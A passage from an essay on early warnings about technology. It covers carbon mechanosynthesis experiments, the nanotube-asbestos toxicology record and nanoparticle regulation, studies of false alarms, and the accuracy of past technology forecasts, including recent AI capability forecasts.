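Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how the company places pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 K (−269°C). Each pair starts at the top of a "tool", a three-legged molecule standing on a flat silicon surface. A second piece of silicon hangs above it. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the upper piece to expose a reactive spot, remove the cap from the tool, and bring the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. The carbon pair bonds to the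 upper silicon and breaks away from the tool when the researchers pull the surfaces apart.

The transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in all, in an X. They also stacked pairs to make chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so if the outcomes are independent, the whole sequence works about 70% of the time.

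A second paper deals with bare silicon, where the same tool was much less reliable. The tool added carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, then replaced the germanium atom at the top of the tool's frame with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 K. The team used it to remove about ten atoms in a row. They could also remove a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step, and they call this a preliminary form of error correction.

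These results show that, with the right molecules, simple mechanical movement can produce a chosen reaction without an enzyme or a liquid, as Drexler argued and Smalley disputed. But the list of reactions is still short, as Smalley predicted, and success depended on preparing the surface as well as designing the tool.

A factory would need far better reliability. The National Research Council pointed out that errors add up as a product gets more parts. At 93% reliability per step, 100 steps would succeed only about once in 1,400 attempts unless the machine could correct its mistakes. Current technology is even further from the necessary scale. Drexler's design would assemble a kilogram in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each device added a million atoms a second, roughly the speed he proposed, the factory would need about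 five million billion devices working at once.

CBN's equipment is also far from being able to copy itself. Chemists make the tools by ordinary methods, and each tool delivers one pair of carbon atoms before researchers have to move to a new one. Still, the work is a reason to reconsider whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible, since skeptics can no longer object that nobody has demonstrated the basic step.

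### The warning about particles

Nanoparticles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material, partly because they have more surface area for their mass. Dividing a cube into smaller cubes with sides a thousandth as long increases the total surface area a thousandfold, so more of the material can react with cells or lung tissue. Some nanoparticles may also reach parts of the body that larger particles cannot.

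In 1998 *Science* asked in a headline whether carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, might be the next asbestos. Both materials can form long, thin, durable fibres. But toxicologists were slow to investigate. According to *The New Atlantis*, the chemist Vicki Colvin said in 2002 that her team had been "stunned" to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials, even though the field had more than 12,000 citations a year.

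In their 2004 report, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a full safety assessment of nanoparticles before companies could use them in products. They also wanted factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles as hazardous and avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible. Two years later they were "seriously concerned at the lack of progress".

One widely reported early study found brain damage in fish exposed to the ball-shaped carbon molecules that Smalley had helped to discover. Later experiments suggested that a solvent used to prepare the molecules may have caused much of the harm in such tests.

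Experiments gave more support to the comparison with asbestos. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected 50 micrograms of nanotubes or asbestos into the abdomens of mice. The membrane there resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes a cancer called mesothelioma. Within a week, long nanotubes and long asbestos fibres had caused similar inflammation and small lumps of immune cells. Short or tangled nanotubes had little effect. Immune cells can swallow and remove short fibres, but they fail to enclose long ones, so they keep releasing substances that damage the tissue.

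Poland's team called this a pilot study. The mice had not breathed in the nanotubes, and a week was too short for cancer to develop. Later animal studies strengthened the evidence that one long, stiff type, MWCNT-7, can cause cancer. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify other nanotubes. In a later study, rats that inhaled MWCNT-7 for two years developed lung tumours. In 2022 an expert committee of the EU's chemicals agency concluded that a wider group of long, multi-walled tubes should count as presumed human carcinogens.

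The warning was therefore right about some particles, but nanoparticles vary too much to be called safe or dangerous as a group. There is little evidence on whether these particles cause cancer in people. Asbestos usually takes decades to cause mesothelioma, so a lack of cases among nanotube workers would not yet be very reassuring.

### Rules for particles already on sale

Regulators at first tried to apply laws written for other products. The New Atlantis describes a Samsung washing machine that released silver ions. The US Environmental Protection Agency could regulate the machine as a pesticide because Samsung advertised that it killed bacteria. Samsung could escape the rule by dropping that claim, without changing the machine. In 2006, Berkeley, California, passed the first American rule specifically for nanomaterials, which required companies to disclose their work with them.

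The European Union went further. Cosmetics companies there have had to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists since 2013, and companies registering chemicals have had to provide specific information about nanoscale forms since 2020. The American agency introduced a one-time reporting requirement in 2017. Most of these rules help regulators learn what companies are making, and none is a general ban on nanoparticles.

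Titanium dioxide shows how hard it can be to regulate beyond requiring disclosure. The EU banned this white pigment from food in 2022 because its food safety agency could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. The EU had also classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled, but a court annulled that classification in 2022, finding that regulators had misjudged the reliability of an important study. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in August 2025. The authorities could not easily agree on how strong the evidence had to be, even for a product that had been on sale for decades.

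### Money, research and rules

According to The New Atlantis, by about 2007 the US government was spending $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology and nothing on the kind of molecular machines Drexler envisioned. But these figures reflect what the government wanted to develop, and most of the $1.4 billion had nothing to do with safety. The table compares the attention the two dangers received.

| | Self-replicating or atomically precise machines | Nanoparticles |
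|---|---|---|
| Money | Foresight Institute revenue of $814,135 in 2013, for all its work | About $100 million a year for US safety research by the early 2010s |
| Research | Theoretical designs and a few pages in official reviews | Dozens of toxicity studies by 2007 and thousands since |
| Rules | Voluntary guidelines | Labelling, registration, reporting and some restrictions |

Work on the risks of nanoparticles received at least a hundred times as much money as preparation for the risks of molecular machines, even if all of the Foresight Institute's work is counted as preparation. The difference was mostly reasonable. People were already inhaling nanoparticles, toxicologists could test them on animals, and regulators had companies to regulate, whereas there was no assembler to test.

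Little effort goes into shaping the development of molecular machines, but that also matters less while few people are trying to build them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, which advises people choosing a career, describes the problem as less urgent because investment in developing the technology is low. That reason would weaken if CBN's progress attracted many competitors.

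### Whether grey goo drew attention away from particles

The order of events gives little support to the idea that stories about runaway replicators ("grey goo") delayed research on nanoparticle safety. They might have done so if concern is scarce, as Nordmann argued. Colvin found no toxicology studies in 2002, two years after Joy's essay, but dozens followed while grey goo was at its most famous. By 2007, The New Atlantis described a broad consensus forming on only one ethical issue, the safety of particles.

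Fear of replicators may even have helped draw attention to the risks of nanoparticles. In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and a few months later the British government asked the two academies for their report, which covered particles at length and replicators only briefly. But the government might well have commissioned the report anyway, because activists were already campaigning against nanoparticles and companies feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food.

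Drexler says that fear of grey goo diverted attention from research directions and strategic competition. He thinks scientists who wanted to protect ordinary nanotechnology from the scare began to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible. If he is right, a bad version of the warning about machines displaced a better one, and nanoparticles had little to do with it. But Drexler was defending his own proposal, and Smalley had scientific objections to it as well as a political motive.

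Nordmann and Rip make a different complaint, that ethicists neglected real problems. Philosophers could spend too much time on imaginary machines while toxicologists, who have different skills and funders, kept testing particles.

### Why the warning about machines is unresolved

No assembler has ever existed, so nobody has observed what one would do. The warning does not meet Hansen and Tickner's standard for a false alarm either. Regulators never acted on it, and there is not good evidence that the danger is unreal in Smalley's arguments or the slow progress since 1986, though both are reasons to think it less likely.

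Joy's deadline passed without assemblers arriving. Suppose that someone in 2000 gave assemblers a 50% chance of being possible and, if they were, a 70% chance of arriving by 2020. By 2020, that person should have lowered the first figure to about 23%. Someone who also started at 50%, but gave possible assemblers only a 10% chance of arriving by 2020, should have lowered it to about 47%. A missed deadline should therefore reduce confidence that a technology is possible much more among people who expected it soon than among those who expected a long wait.

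There is also much less reason now to fear an accident, because Drexler and Phoenix showed that manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. The possibility of deliberate misuse remains unresolved.

### What to do in 2000

When Joy's essay appeared in 2000, there was no good evidence of when self-replicating machines might be built, and there was serious dispute about whether they could work. That would have justified an independent review of feasibility and some experiments on the most doubtful steps. Open Philanthropy reports an estimate by the physicist Richard Jones that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That is about $15 million a year, or only about 1% of what the US government spent on nanotechnology in 2007. However, the same experiments could bring the danger closer, as Szilard's proposed search for a chain reaction might have done,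 so a cautious funder might have started with the review and a few small tests.

It would also have made sense to pay a few people to watch for progress. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought that close observers were very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Such observers would have cost little and would have noticed results like CBN's long before anyone had a factory. Spending on specific defences made less sense, because nobody knew what a working machine would look like. Drexler's design had already changed from the free-living assemblers of 1986 to the desktop factories of 1992. Giving up whole fields of research would have been worse still, because it would have sacrificed many likely benefits to prevent a danger that nobody could describe accurately.

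The same reader should have spent more on nanoparticles, and sooner. Nanotubes were publicly known to resemble asbestos, factories were increasing production, and Poland's test needed only mice, a microscope and a week. Yet that experiment came ten years after the headline in *Science*. A planner could have put nanoparticles first because of the exposure and the ease of testing, without ranking assemblers any further down because they didn't exist.

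## Larger samples: false alarms, early action and technology forecasts

Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer, climate change and nanotechnology are famous cases, so they cannot show how often warnings prove right or predicted technologies arrive. For better evidence, researchers have studied lists of alleged false alarms, past attempts to deal with distant problems, and old technology forecasts.

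### 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often argue that governments acting on weak evidence will regulate many harmless things. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched for cases that someone had called needless regulation. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner published the full list of 88 cases, most of which came from a few critics' books and articles. For each case, they consulted reviews by international bodies, then reviews by national agencies, and then journals if they found neither.

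Only four cases met their definition of a false alarm, which requires both regulatory action and good later evidence of safety.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
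| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food in the United States, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Critics had also listed global warming and ozone depletion as false alarms.

The swine flu campaign began after 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others feared that distribution would take too long, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. President Ford chose to vaccinate everyone.

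About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients, and the government stopped the campaign that December. It had spent over $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much. The campaign also left the country with a national system for detecting disease. Hansen and Tickner think the decision may have been reasonable on the evidence of the time, though it received too little open debate.

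Cox criticised the 2007 version of the study for defining a "real" risk too loosely. It could count a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure. It also treated some statistical associations as proof of cause. These objections could change the result substantially. Of the 32 cases Hansen and Tickner considered settled, they classed 28 as real risks and four as false alarms. If ten of the 28 were harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 14. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare in this literature.

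The study is much less informative about undeveloped technology, because every entry on its list concerns something that already existed, such as a chemical, a food, a medical product, a disease or an industry. The list also omits the 1970s restrictions on recombinant DNA, which seem to meet the definition.

A false alarm must also have led regulators to act, so the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism does not count. Vaccination rates fell in Britain, but no government restricted the vaccine. People who worry about scarce attention would still see that as a harm. Regulators rarely have anything to regulate when a technology does not exist, so most mistaken warnings about such technologies would not qualify as false alarms.

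### The warnings people collect

The sociologist Allan Mazur started from public controversies instead of critics' complaints. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he took 31 health scares from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed. With a generation of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. His false alarm rate of 42% is much higher than Hansen and Tickner's four out of 88 (about 5%), largely because he counted mistaken warnings whether or not anyone had acted on them.

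Mazur found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or campaign group. They were also more often right when they appeared on their own rather than among many other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT fits neither, because she was writing as a journalist, soon after several other scares.

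Lawless's list leaves out warnings that never became controversial. Other collections are even more selective. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* counts only five examples of precautionary action among the 34 case studies in the agency's two volumes of late lessons. The agency set out to learn from delayed action, so these case studies can't be used to estimate how often governments ignore sound warnings.

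A collection of famous warnings can mislead us about how often warnings are right. Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings and 100 are right. If historians remember half of the correct warnings but only 2% of the mistaken ones, they will remember 50 correct warnings and 18 mistaken ones. Someone who studied only these would conclude that warnings are right about 74% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The bias can also go the other way, because a warning that people heed may prevent the harm that would have made it famous.

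### The search for another Szilard

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who tried to solve a severe, complicated problem decades ahead, without much scientific support or any way to learn from mistakes. Work on the risks of advanced AI seems to have these features, and AI Impacts wanted to know whether people had attempted such work in the past and failed, or had not attempted it.

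The researcher Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, found through internet searches, colleagues and a reward for suggestions. He scored each from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The number of years ahead that people had acted made up about 45% of the total score, the lack of feedback on whether their solution would work 23%, and the complexity of the prediction 11%. The rest depended on how new and how severe the threat was, how little other scientists worried about it, and how specific the solution was.

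Szilard's work, which AI Impacts had already studied, scored 7.24, higher than any of the new cases. The average was 5.6. Antibiotic resistance came closest at 7.11, because Alexander Fleming had warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin might breed resistant microbes. Other leads included seed banks, preparation for solar storms and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

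These scores are too rough to rank the leading cases. Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80% above his low ones, and for more than half the cases the high estimate exceeded Szilard's score. The survey also credits Fleming with warning more than 20 years before anyone documented penicillin-resistant bacteria, but doctors had reported resistant staphylococci by 1944. This timing error affects the most heavily weighted criterion.

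Some efforts that seemed to lack feedback turned out to have enough to help the people preparing. Switzerland, for example, built mountain defences against an invasion that never came, but its army could learn which weapons worked by watching other countries fight. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common, in which case people preparing for advanced AI will probably get some too, or that AI may be unusual because people have only one chance to control it. Another possibility is that efforts without feedback leave fewer records, so a half-hour search tends to miss them.

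Only two of the 20 leads clearly involved a technology that nobody had built. Both were attempts to protect encryption from quantum computers, and Korzekwa found too little information to score one of them. The survey measures foresight rather than success, so it cannot show whether early efforts tend to fail. Its main result is that good examples are hard to find in 10 to 20 hours.

### How often predicted technologies arrive

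There is much more evidence on technology forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the list. They rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communication did best, at about 80%. The best-rated predictions included widespread business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

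In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) judged that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's main 100 forecasts came true. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, with odds that imply probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave the main 100 more than 83%. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. When similar forecasters give a technology a 90% chance, a planner should start from a probability closer to 45%.

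Earlier forecasters did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts were barely more accurate than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more reliable than predictions of change, which counts against treating no change as the safe assumption. Forecasters were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. Estimates of how likely an undeveloped technology is to cause harm once it arrives may therefore need a wider margin of error than estimates of how likely it is to arrive.

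Later studies used stricter rules about dates. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-term forecasts did.

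Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to 435 forecasts from the 1960s onwards, on subjects from population to energy. Of the 128 about technology, 37% succeeded. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten, but the rule allows longer forecasts a wider range, 18 years for a 30-year forecast compared with six for a ten-year one.

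The most favourable result comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published in the 1990s or soon after. Between four and ten senior army scientists scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
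|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 from 1967 | Happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 years or more ahead | Happened close to the predicted date | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military, for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |

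Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti accepted a tested system in any country, even if no army used it, and gave credit for partly correct predictions. They also removed caveats from the original forecasts, which made them sound more definite than they were. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which is a more serious limitation for catastrophic risks.

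In the earlier comparison between an existing danger and the home fabricator, the fabricator ranked first if its chance of arriving within 50 years was above about 10%. Every result in the table is above that, but this only weakly supports ranking the fabricator first, because most of these forecasters chose technologies they thought likely, and many of those technologies needed no new science.

### Too early or too late

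Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts. These findings seem to contradict the common view that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, a view that *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts as generally true.

The way Mullins measured errors explains much of the difference. She compared the predicted date with the date when the event happened, so an event that has never happened has no error to measure. Suppose forecasters expect ten technologies in 2000. Three arrive in 1995, three in 2005 and four never. The average error for the six that arrived is zero, even though the forecasters were too optimistic about the other four. Predictions that come true therefore show no clear bias towards early or late dates, but once failed predictions are included, forecasts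 tend to be too early.

The pattern also differs between fields. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay looked back at the Hudson Institute's list and found that projecting past trends in materials, transport and medicine forward from 1966 would have predicted far more change than occurred. Only in electronics would it have predicted too little. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their falling costs and rising power already followed steady trends in 1967.

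All these studies start with predictions, so they cannot count technologies that nobody foresaw. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps their most serious limitation. A record of failed predictions can therefore make the period that followed seem less eventful than it was.

### Who does the scoring

How good a forecaster looks can depend heavily on who is judging. In 2022 the research firm Arb scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Holden Karnofsky, who had asked whether futurists' records were as bad as people say. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Heinlein's was poor and Clarke's was in between. He concluded that the overall record seemed fine.

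The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed a mostly different group of futurists later that year and was much harsher. He put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, whereas Kurzweil had given himself 86% for his predictions about 2009. Luu thought the few people with good records knew their subjects in depth. That conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise hardly helped, though Luu's sample was small and he chose it himself.

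Muehlhauser argued in a 2019 essay that such evidence can show little about how well people could forecast if they tried. Old predictions are often too vague to score. Few include probabilities, so it is rarely possible to check whether events a forecaster called 70% likely happened 70% of the time. It is also hard to tell how difficult a prediction was, or whether its author was trying to be accurate rather than to entertain readers or win funding. These problems equally weaken confident claims that long-range forecasting works and confident claims that it fails.

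### Forecasts with probabilities

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute avoids several of these problems by asking precise questions and recording probabilities in advance. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) forecast existential risks. By 2025 it could score some of the early answers.

Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached it that July. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, specifically green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. This matches the older split between computing and physical technology. People who worried more about extinction were as accurate in the short run as those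 who worried less.

In another study, the institute asked biosecurity experts about an AI that could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The typical expert expected such an AI after 2030 and thought it would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. When the institute and its partners tested existing models in 2025, one had already reached that level. Anyone still postponing the risk because the technology did not exist would have been wrong about the technology. The result does not show that the experts' 1.5% estimate was right, and Wise's work is a reason to trust that estimate less than the forecast of the capability.

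### Four futures from 2007

Four of the futures that Nordmann called incredible are specific enough to check, at least partly. For life extension, the table uses a 2006 newspaper scenario that he quoted, because the broader hope of ending ageing had no date.

| Future | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication through a brain implant at about the speed of speech | 2020 | Missed; about half that speed by 2023 |
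| Human-level artificial intelligence | About 2050 | Not yet due; faster progress than most forecasters expected |
| Molecular manufacturing | 2027 to 2057 | Not yet due; no factory, but some controlled reactions |
| Life expectancy of 110 | 2036 | Not yet due; very unlikely |

The forecast that implants would match the speed of natural speech by 2020 failed. Nordmann equated the 2006 rate of 40 bits a minute with five letters a minute. Natural speech runs at roughly 150 words, or 750 letters, a minute, so the rate had to grow by about 43% a year to reach that speed by 2020. In 2017 the best result from an implant was about 39 letters a minute. In 2023 two American teams reached 62 and 78 words a minute with paralysed patients, though the computer got about a quarter of the words wrong. Growth from 2006 to the faster 2023 result averaged about 29% a year.

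Nordmann was also right that controlling a device is different from reading minds, since these implants mostly detect a patient's attempts to move the mouth and throat. But the privacy question he dismissed has become practical. In 2025 researchers showed that an implant could pick up some sentences that patients only imagined saying, and they tested a mental password to stop it from decoding private thoughts. The people who raised the question in 2006 were almost 20 years early, and it still affects few patients.

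Nordmann's scepticism about artificial intelligence now looks mistaken. Twenty years after the Bostrom essay he criticised, AI models find flaws in encryption that specialists missed. People can still argue about what counts as human-level AI, and machines remain far less capable of physical work, but the possibility of human-level AI clearly deserved attention. Anyone who had discounted all four futures equally heavily would have made their worst mistake on AI.

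Molecular manufacturing has neither arrived nor failed. The dates in Nordmann's example range from next year to 31 years from now. A working factory by next year is practically impossible, since researchers in Ottawa are still placing carbon atoms two at a time.

The newspaper scenario about ageing looks much less accurate. The highest national life expectancies are about 85 years, so reaching 110 by 2036 would take a gain of 25 years in a decade. A 2024 study led by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky found that life expectancy gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. Nobody has broken the record of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Drugs such as rapamycin lengthen the lives of mice, by roughly a tenth in one well-known experiment, but no treatment has stopped ageing in any mammal.
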